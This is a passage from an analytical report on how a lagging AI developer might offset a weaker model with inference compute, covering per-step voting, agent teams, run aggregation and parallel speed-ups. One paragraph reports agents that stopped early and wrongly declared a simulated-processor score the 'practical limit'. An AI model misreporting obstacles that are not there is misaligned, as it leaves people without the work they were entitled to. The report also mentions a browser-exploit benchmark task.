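The repeated answers that ended so many of McFadyen and colleagues' runs also appear in other set-ups. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) studied three methods in which a model builds on its earlier answers without outside feedback. In the first, the model summarises its last answer and tries again. In the second, it criticises its last answer and revises it. The third keeps 12 answers at a time and has the model write new ones based on random selections from them. They tested each method with three open-weight models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of reasoning games.

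The researchers use "attractor" to mean a set of answers that a run enters and rarely leaves. On average, 53.8% of runs entered one within the first four rounds. The share ranged from 23% to 89% and was generally highest for the method that keeps 12 answers. Getting stuck does no harm if the answer is correct, so the researchers compared pairs of runs by the same model on the same question. In 15.4% of the pairs in which both runs ended in an attractor, one was stuck on wrong answers while the other had found a correct one. They estimated that escaping the bad attractors could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points.

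Their remedy, published in September 2026, was to switch between models at random during a run, because one model may make progress where another is stuck. Mixing GPT-OSS-120B with two much smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B, reduced the average share of runs stuck within four rounds from 53% to 32%. It also raised coverage to 3.3 points above that of independent attempts.

Final accuracy was harder to improve. Switching models also made a run more likely to abandon a correct answer, and simple mixtures were less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B alone. A version that adjusted the mixture during the run, to balance exploring new answers against keeping good ones, beat GPT-OSS-120B alone by 2.2 points on olympiad problems and 2.3 on the games, and cost less.

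A follower can copy this method with open-weight models, and the added models can be much weaker than its best one. Mixing helped least when the models came from the same family or had similar abilities. Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models because of the cost, so the size of the benefit for a follower only slightly behind the leader is unknown.

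## Splitting long tasks into small steps and voting on each

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 runs. At 99.9%, it completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time. A small gap in per-step reliability between leader and follower can therefore become a very large gap in success rates on long tasks.

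### The half-life of an agent

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, which would be a simple explanation for METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is then its half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. If the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, it can handle tasks only about a third as long as its half-life, and at 99% only about a seventieth as long.

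Suppose the follower's agent has a half-life of one hour and the leader's has one of four hours. On a 16-hour task, the leader's agent succeeds 6% of the time and the follower's about once in 65,000 runs. Even with a perfect checker, the follower would need about 4,200 runs to match the leader's chance of success in a single run.

Ord later abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the curve exp[−(t/s)^κ], where t is the length of the task and s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is lower. The estimates of κ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.6, the follower in the example would need nine runs instead of 4,200, if every 16-hour task had the average success rate.

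That condition may not hold. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve. In one simulation, every task had a constant failure rate, yet the fitted κ was 0.53. If the average success rate comes mostly from a few easy tasks, extra runs help much less on the rest. Zhao also used repeated runs of the same tasks in METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. For some of the strongest models it appeared to rise, but this conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

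Zhao then tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. Most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to about that of a short chain. Splitting a long task can therefore make each step more reliable, but only if the intermediate results are correct.

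### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined this kind of splitting with voting. Several copies of a model independently do the same small step, and the system accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. New copies then start the next step from that answer. Unlike voting on whole answers, voting on each step stops a mistake before later steps can build on it.

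The chance of success follows from a symmetry. Suppose that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Every sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The vote therefore picks the correct answer with probability 1/[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k], and the chance of completing all n steps is

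success = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−n).

Without voting, a model that is 99% reliable on each step has about a 1 in 10^4365 chance of completing a million steps correctly. If the model votes on each step until one answer leads by k votes, the chance is still negligible with k = 2, but it is 36% with k = 3 and 99% with k = 4. Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the average number of votes per step only from 3.1 to 4.1.

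The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every step has the same success rate. Having only two candidate answers is a pessimistic assumption, since wrong votes that are spread over several answers are less likely to win. Under these assumptions, a weaker model needs surprisingly few extra votes to complete a million steps with a 95% chance of success:

| Success rate per vote | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
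|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | no lead suffices | – |

A follower whose model makes a hundred times as many errors as the leader's (10% instead of 0.1%) needs only about 3.3 times as many votes. The leader can use voting too, but once both sides complete the task almost every time, the leader's better model only saves it money. The follower's cost rises steeply as its model's success rate on each step falls toward 50%.

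The number of votes needed per step grows slowly with the length of the task. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 95% chance of completing the whole task requires the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes for a thousand steps, four for a million and six for a billion. The total number of votes for n steps grows roughly as n ln n. Votes on the same step can run in parallel, but the steps must run one after another, so at five seconds per step a million steps take 58 days however many chips the follower has.

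The steps also have to be small. If each copy did 1,000 steps before each vote, two copies would rarely produce the same correct sequence. A million-step task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as it would with a vote on every step, according to a formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each copy received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position.

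The researchers first estimated error rates on a sample of moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives the projected cost of a 95% chance of success for ten set-ups, including these:

| Model | Errors per step | Lead needed (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
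| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | none | – |

The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and it solved the whole puzzle without an error. A more expensive reasoning model would have raised the total cost even if it never made a mistake, because the system still had to call it a million times. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B made 16 times as many errors as GPT-4.1 mini but would have cost half as much. The researchers rejected it only because its hosting service was less reliable.

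However, a lower price per token does not always make the whole task cheaper. GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token of the closed-weight models compared, but it needed so many votes that it would have cost 12 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini. Voting could not help Llama-3.2-3B because it got every sampled move wrong.

The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because they often came from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong. Without this filter, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. One move took 18 votes to settle, though it did not look unusual.

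The experiment shows that voting can nearly eliminate random slips in carrying out a known procedure. It doesn't show that a weak model can find the procedure, and a short computer program could have made the same moves without error. Cognizant's announcement of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes extending the method to planning and generating ideas as the next step. In a small follow-up on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini propose how to split each problem and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. No person had to supply the split, but multiplication has a well-known method and exact answers.

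### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

Voting on a step, like voting on a whole answer, lowers accuracy if the model's most common answer is wrong. One such step is enough to make the whole task fail, even if the model is almost perfect on the others. If a model picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, requiring the winning move to lead by four votes reduces the chance of success on that step to 16%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to 2%.

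*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The models again had the solution strategy in their prompts. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, voting on every move raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces on each side, which takes 168 moves, voting raised it only from 0% to 16%. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and taking more votes led to the same mistake.

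The remedy was to have copies predict eight moves ahead when the first votes disagreed, which could expose a bad move through its consequences. This raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56%. However, it makes the steps less isolated from each other, and it starts only if the copies disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they all make.

### Information lost between steps

In the Towers of Hanoi, a copy needs to know only the previous move and the current position. Most work can't be summarized so compactly. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split ordinary mathematics problems into stages, without voting, to measure how much losing information reduces accuracy. Gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the problems in MATH-500 with a single call. When the work was split across four successive calls and each received only the previous one's output, it solved 15%. Giving every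 stage the original problem as well raised this only to 55.5%.

Newer models had the same difficulty. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of the problems in one call but 45% in the restricted pipeline. Much of the loss came from instructions to pass on only the question and the quantities in the problem. In a three-stage version, Gemma-3-12B's loss fell from 36.5 percentage points to 7 when it was told to keep the relationships between the quantities too.

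Voting can't recover a fact that none of the copies has seen, so a follower needs a person or a good enough model to decide what information each step must pass on. Giving every copy the whole problem prevents some facts from being lost, but it uses more tokens and brings back the long prompts that made early steps less reliable in Zhao's experiment.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model have the same weights, so a question that misleads one often misleads the others. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, estimates how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

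effective votes = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With ρ at 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number are worth only 3.3. Giving the copies different reasoning strategies did not solve the problem.

Strong models can make the same mistake each time they answer a question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared single answers with votes over five answers on the American law-school admission test. The frontier models made few errors but usually repeated them in all five answers, so voting had almost nothing to correct. A small 7-billion-parameter model's answers varied much more, but voting raised its score by only 3.9 points, which could be chance.

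Agreement can therefore be a poor sign of correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an analysis by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is imprecise because the data came from students' runs with no record of the exact model version.

Having different models vote is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model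 was right on 98.4%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured the benefit of mixing model families. It used the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to infer whether each model treated a claim as true. With one method of inferring this, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for mixed pairs.

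Even a weak correlation between copies' errors matters over a million steps. If two copies each have an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). With an error rate of 1%, both would be wrong on about 100 steps in a million if their errors were independent, and on about 1,090 if the correlation were 0.1.

These correlations come mostly from difficult questions and may be lower on simple steps. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, no move had an error in both runs, even though the model's error rate implies about 22 errors in each. In Checkers Jumping, different models had trouble with mostly different moves, so a mixed group might complete steps that a single model would fail. A follower can check for shared errors before a long run by giving several models sample steps with known answers and counting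 how often they fail on the same ones.

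## Teams of agents working on one task

Agents on a team share notes as they go, whereas copies that vote on a step never see one another's work. An agent on a team can build on another's discovery, skip an approach that a teammate has found to fail, or take a part of the task that nobody else is doing. A follower that runs independent attempts gets at most the best result that one agent can reach alone, but a team can combine several agents' partial results into something better.

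However, agents working as a team use tokens to write and read messages. If every agent reads every message, the total reading grows roughly with the square of the team's size, since a team of ten has 90 pairs of writer and reader and a team of 100 has 9,900. Agents may also repeat each other's experiments, wait for one another, or copy one idea so widely that none of them explores the alternatives.

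### Ten teams of ten

In November 2026 Wang and colleagues compared 100 agents working alone, in ten teams of ten and, on four of the twelve tasks, in one large team. Their main model was Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks included writing fast code for graphics chips, locating a source of groundwater pollution from well measurements, filling gaps in a long Lean proof and exploiting a browser flaw. Each agent had its own workspace and 12 hours (six for the browser flaw), and on most tasks it could submit work to an automatic scorer while working. Team members could also post notes on a shared forum and read each other's. Teams had no manager or assigned roles. A team's score was the best score among its members.

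| Task | Average lone agent | Average team of ten | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs completed (%) | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Graph Node Classification (0–100) | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Chip code for an attention layer (calls per millisecond) | 7.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Browser exploit (0–16) | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Ad placement (0–100) | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
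| Chip code for decoding (tokens per millisecond) | 0.72 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The best of ten teams scored 27% higher than the best of 100 lone agents, averaged over all twelve tasks. On the Lean task and the attention-layer task, even an average team did better than the best of 100 lone agents, so more independent attempts would probably not have matched the teams' results. Almost every attempt at the decoding task failed, so team members had little to share. Each best-of-ten figure comes from only ten or eleven team runs, so one lucky team can change it a lot.

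### The expected best of several graded scores

The formulas for coverage treat an answer as right or wrong. Many engineering tasks instead give each attempt a graded score, and the owner wants the highest one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation (spread) σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

expected best = μ + σ·a_N ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N),

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The square-root approximation is good only for very large N. For 10 attempts it gives 2.15 when the exact value is 1.54, and for 100 it gives 3.03 when the exact value is 2.51.

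In Graph Node Classification, an agent writes a program that labels the points of a network. Lone agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. With the exact values, the formula gives

- 100 lone agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.508 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.539 = 92.1

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Grouping the agents into teams leaves only ten samples to choose from instead of 100, but the teams' higher average more than makes up for this. By the same formula, reaching 92.1 would take about 1,700 lone agents. On this task, letting agents talk to one another raised the score about as much as using 17 times the compute would have.

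The formula also shows how many attempts a follower needs to match one average attempt by the leader. The answer depends on the leader's lead, measured in units of the follower's own spread:

| Leader's lead (in spreads) | Attempts the follower needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | about 450 |
| 4 | about 19,000 |

A follower whose attempts vary widely can therefore make up a much larger lead than one whose attempts all score about the same. Raising the average score, for example through teamwork, improves the best score by the same amount at every budget, while extra attempts add less and less. If teams of ten and lone agents have the same spread of scores, teamwork has to raise the average by 0.97 standard deviations to justify using ten agents per attempt when the budget is 100 agents, but by only 0.73 when it is 1,000. A follower with more chips should therefore use more of them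 to improve each attempt.

Real scores are less regular than a bell curve. On nine of the twelve tasks, the formula predicted a higher score for the best of 100 lone agents than any lone agent had reached. On the attention-layer task, lone agents' scores clustered just below 12, and the formula predicted a 0.8% gain from using teams, but the measured gain was 40%. Where a model has a ceiling like this, a follower would need more attempts than the table above gives.

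### What happens inside a team

When Wang and colleagues increased a single team from 64 agents to 100, its average score fell on all four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 lone agents. One large team is also a single sample, so its owner can't pick the best of several. The evidence is thin because the researchers ran only one or two teams of 100 per task, and the forum's index showed these teams only unread posts and the newest 100 titles. On Graph Node Classification, the best result came from two teams of 50, which both scored 100.

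The researchers also read the forum posts, in which agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored. Good results spread quickly. In one run on the pollution task, six of eight teammates resubmitted a newly found solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team, but it can draw a large one towards a single approach. Agents often announced an experiment before running it so that nobody else would try the same one. In the two runs where the researchers could match these announcements to submissions, about a third named a setting that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

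Teams did worse when one agent acted as manager, assigning the work, and the others reported only to it. On three tasks, managed teams scored below both unmanaged teams and lone agents at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average unmanaged team scored 76.5. The other agents had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries with each other only through it.

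Part of the benefit of a very small team comes from having another attempt. On Graph Node Classification, a team of two working for six hours averaged 57.4, compared with 52.7 for one agent working for 12 hours. But the better of two agents that never communicated averaged 57.6.

A follower may also have to train its model for teamwork. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of organising agents that lowered the scores of two models without such training, each on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Apodex (2026) trained a model substantially smaller than many frontier systems to divide work, delegate it and combine the results. Run as a team, the model had the highest scores in the company's comparisons on a finance benchmark and a scientific research benchmark. That result combines the effects of better training and more inference compute.

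### A small model's teams against GPT-5.6-sol

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen teams and GPT-5.6-sol agents the same budget, enough to run five GPT-5.6-sol agents, and the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. On the Lean task, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 and the GPT-5.6-sol agents scored 47.9. Four Qwen teams scored 29.0, against 19.7 for the GPT-5.6-sol agents, on a task that infers underground structure from gravity measurements. On Graph Node Classification, three Qwen teams scored 86.9 against 84.6. The Qwen teams also won on a task about choosing which data to label.

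GPT-5.6-sol won on the pollution task, ad placement and the attention-layer code, where one of its runs reached 20.2 and the best Qwen team reached 16.5. It also won on balancing work between chips, by 0.78 to 0.77. Several of these differences are small, and the best score among five agents depends heavily on chance.

Each 12-hour Qwen agent cost $18.16, its share of the rent for a server with four Nvidia H200 chips. GPT-5.6-sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens at list price, with a discount for text that the server had already processed. Because the list price includes OpenAI's margin, OpenAI could probably run many more than five agents for the same money. However, the choice of prices did not systematically favour Qwen, since the Qwen teams won on six tasks instead of four when the researchers priced both models by the token.

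On at least one task, Graph Node Classification, the price of GPT-5.6-sol agents hardly matters. They averaged 83.0, and the best of five runs scored 84.6, which implies a standard deviation of only about 1.4. Even if the same money bought 100 GPT-5.6-sol agents instead of five, their expected best score would be about 86.5, still slightly below the scores of the three Qwen teams. But when the budget was the price of a single GPT-5.6-sol agent, no Qwen setup reached 83.0.

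A more serious limitation is that the experiment ran the frontier model only as single agents. A team of five GPT-5.6-sol agents would have needed to average only 3.9 points more than a single agent to match the Qwen teams on this task, and working in teams of ten had raised Qwen's own average by 27 points. The experiment shows that, on tasks with an automatic scorer, a follower who organises its agents well can sometimes beat a leader who only runs a better model repeatedly. Whether the follower would still win if the leader also used teams was not tested.

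### Smaller gains for stronger models

Some evidence suggests that a leader would gain less from teams. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B. On Graph Node Classification and two other tasks, teams and lone agents now tied. On the Lean task, lone agents were about one point ahead. On the task of speeding up an image-recognition network, the teams' lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. On the pollution task and the attention-layer code, teams still did better at every budget.

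Teams help little when a single agent already comes close to the best possible score. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a single agent correctly answered 83.73% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and a multi-agent set-up correctly answered 86.57%. A follower can catch up on such tasks, but both the leader and the follower can gain from teams on tasks that are still hard for the leader's model.

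The browser task is scored from 0 to 16, in steps towards a complete exploit. Ten teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents, 100 agents in all, scored at most 7. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lone agents and teams both reached 16. On this task, a follower limited to Qwen3.8-27B would have gained far more from changing its model than from organising its agents into teams.

### Teams that stall until they forget

Long runs by a team can stall for the same reasons as long runs by a single agent. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (October 2026), Tan, Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four tasks, including a programming contest, a grid puzzle and code for a simulated processor. They gave the same amount of money to one agent, to four separate agents and to a team of four that could read one another's solutions. As their records of past attempts grew, agents in all three set-ups made smaller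 changes and used fewer tokens to reason about them.

The remedy was to have the team discard its conversations and earlier solutions three times during a run, keep only the best solution so far and start again from it. This team did better than the other two set-ups on every task. On average it scored 10% better than four separate agents and 22% better than a single agent.

To test the effect of forgetting itself, the researchers took stalled runs from the programming contest and gave each agent 30 more proposals, either with or without making it forget first.

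| Stalled run | Gain from continuing | Gain after forgetting | Cost of continuing | Cost after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting reduced the cost because the agents no longer had to reread a long history at every turn. Each result comes from three repetitions, and the team's gain varied so much between them that its advantage over separate agents is uncertain.

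A follower can therefore waste most of a large compute budget. On the simulated processor, single agents spent 66% of their money on turns that produced no new solution, almost always because the agent declared that it could not improve further. One stopped at 1,710 processor cycles and called this the practical limit, but the team that forgot got down to 1,077. Forgetting is easy to copy and doesn't require a better model, but it only delays the plateau. In the programming contest, the average score rose by 11.2% after the first reset but by only 1.7% after the third.

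### Combining answers without a scorer

Without an automatic scorer, a team of agents has to choose its best answer itself. In debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own before a vote. In a mixture of agents, one layer of copies proposes answers, each later layer reads the previous layer's answers and rewrites them, and a final copy merges the results. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, May 2026) compared these methods with majority voting, using Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from many academic fields.

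A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about 20 times as much compute, the best result was 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a mixture of agents. Debate improved up to four agents and then got worse. More rounds of discussion had no clear effect or lowered accuracy. The mixture was still improving at the largest size tested, five copies and four layers. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of almost three points, so the ranking of the three methods is less certain than the finding that they all beat a single answer.

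These gains are modest for 20 times the compute. On questions the model solved less than a quarter of the time, accuracy rose from 8.4% to only 17.4%. Wunderlich and colleagues also found that running a larger model once could be more accurate and cheaper than giving a smaller one more inference compute. A follower can't make up for a weak model on such hard questions just by adding debaters.

On longer research tasks, the follower can gain more by combining whole runs. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran each model eight times independently on each question in six benchmarks of web research and expert questions. Another agent then searched the records of those runs, compared their evidence and wrote a final answer. Because this agent read only selected passages, it added just 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

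| Model | Parameters | One run | Eight runs combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 billion | 30.0 | 47.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 40.2 | 55.8 | 15.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 billion | 44.0 | 57.3 | 13.3 |

With eight runs, the smallest model did better than the largest did with one. The largest model led by 14.0 points when each had one run and by 9.4 when each had eight, so combining runs narrowed the gap by about a third without a reliable checker. How well it worked depended on the test. For GLM-4.7-Flash, at least one of the eight runs was correct on 59% of the BrowseComp questions, and the combined answer was correct on 56%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 51% and 37%.

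The agent that combines the runs can be a different model from the one that made them. When MiniMax-M2.5 combined runs by GLM-4.7-Flash, the average score was higher than when GLM-4.7-Flash combined its own. On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, MiniMax-M2.5 answered more questions correctly than the eight runs had between them, because it pieced together some correct answers that no single run contained.

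A follower that can buy a little access to the leader's model could therefore use copies of its own model for most of the searching and pay for the leader's model only to combine their findings. The leader could cut off this access, and it can also use cheap copies in the same way. Lee and colleagues tested only 100 to 155 questions per benchmark, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

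### Ten thousand agents on one mathematics problem

Leading laboratories already run very large teams of their best models. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The system proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

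OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. The agents used an internal model that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

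The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about 48,000 per message. GPT-6 Astra, the weaker model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. A follower's model might likewise be good enough to formalise proofs it could not find.

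According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. A wealthy company or state could afford a team of this size.

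OpenAI did not run the same effort with a weaker model or with fewer agents, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the scale. People also directed the work by moving agents between problems, deciding when to share ideas and switching to a better-trained version of the model partway through. The result does show that a group of far more than 100 agents can succeed, but OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the agents kept track of one another's work.

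Customers can also use large teams of agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a modest but tangible improvement* reports that the model can plan a task and start hundreds of parallel sub-agents in one session. Anthropic says this lets it make changes across hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

Extra chips help a follower less when the leader also works at this scale. In the bell-curve model, going from one independent attempt to ten raises the expected best score by 1.54 spreads, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by only about 0.53. If both sides' attempts vary equally and the leader makes 10,000, a follower making 100,000 can match the leader's best only if its average attempt is at most about half a spread worse.

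## Contests where time is short

A follower can make up for a weaker model with extra compute and still lose because its answer arrives too late. More chips always let it produce more tokens per hour, but they shorten the wait for a particular answer only to some extent, depending on what takes up the time.

### Where the time goes

An agent reads its input, writes tokens and waits for tools. If several copies work on the same task, a person or program also has to compare their results.

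Reading is fast because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt at the same time. In September 2026 Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to four commercial models, with reasoning switched off, and measured how long each took to start replying. Based on the curves it fitted, the wait is about 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.6 Sol with a 100,000-token prompt and 18 seconds with an 850,000-token prompt, compared with 3.8 and 20 seconds for Claude Opus 5. These times include network delays and queues. The wait grew in proportion to prompt length for the two Claude models, but faster than that for the two GPT-5.6 models.

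A model takes much longer to write a token than to read one, because each token it writes depends on the ones before it. On the servers that Zarov and colleagues used for their Avalon-M1 experiments, a model read between 14,300 and 20,300 tokens per second but wrote only 37 to 74, so writing a token took roughly 300 times as long as reading one.

Tools add waiting time that doesn't depend on the model's speed. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex may look through code and records of past incidents, change a file and test the result before it answers a request. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the total time as the time the model spends writing plus the time its tools take, summed over all steps. When tools are much slower than the model, the number of steps an agent can take is roughly the time available divided by the time per tool call. More machines can speed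 up some tools, such as a large set of software tests, but not a reply from another company's website or a person's approval of a request.

### A follower that needs ten times as many tokens

Suppose the leader's model solves a task by writing 20,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, which takes 200 seconds. The follower's model writes at the same speed but needs ten times as many tokens, so a single run takes 2,000 seconds. If the work splits into ten separate pieces, ten copies finish it in 200 seconds, and then a model has to compare or combine the results. Commercial models take two to six seconds to start replying to a 200,000-token prompt, according to Epoch AI's curves. Writing a 2,000-token verdict takes another 20 seconds, so the follower finishes after about 225 seconds.

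Most work can't be split completely. If a share s has to run in sequence and n copies divide the rest equally, the follower needs

time = 2,000 × [s + (1 − s)/n] seconds,

plus the time to compare results. Engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

| Share that can't be split | 10 copies | 100 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 s | 20 s | almost 0 s |
| 5% | 290 s | 119 s | 100 s |
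| 10% | 380 s | 218 s | 200 s |
| 25% | 650 s | 515 s | 500 s |
| 50% | 1,100 s | 1,010 s | 1,000 s |
| 100% | 2,000 s | 2,000 s | 2,000 s |

This follower can match the leader's 200 seconds only if at most 10% of its work has to run in sequence, however many copies it runs. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens as the leader, the limit would be 1%. The leader can also split its work. With ten copies and 10% of its work sequential, the leader would finish in 38 seconds.

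Independent attempts at a task with a reliable checker are the best case for a follower. Its copies can all work at the same time, and it can stop as soon as one attempt passes. In the earlier example, a follower with a 2% success rate needed 46 attempts to match the leader's 60%. If each attempt takes as long as the leader's, 46 copies give the follower the same chance of success in the same time.

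Copies that have to coordinate lose some of the time they save. Zarov and colleagues extend Amdahl's law to

time relative to one agent = s + (1 − s)/(nφρ) + d,

where φ is the share of each agent's time that goes to the task and not to communication, ρ is the share of the parallel work that turns out to be useful, and d is any delay from coordination during which no work gets done. Suppose s is 10%, ten copies take part, φ and ρ are both 80% and d is 5%. The follower then needs about 580 seconds instead of 380. If d is as large as the share that can be split, no team of any size is faster than a single agent.

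Splitting a task can also lower the quality of the result. In experiments with machine-checked programs, Gloeckle and colleagues tried breaking each proof into smaller goals and giving them to up to 128 agents with eight rounds each. This allowed twice as many rounds in total as their 16 independent agents had, but the share of Verina tasks solved fell by 7.4 points for Claude 4.5 Opus, 6.9 for GPT-5 and 11.4 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It rose by 2.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

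### Paying for faster tokens

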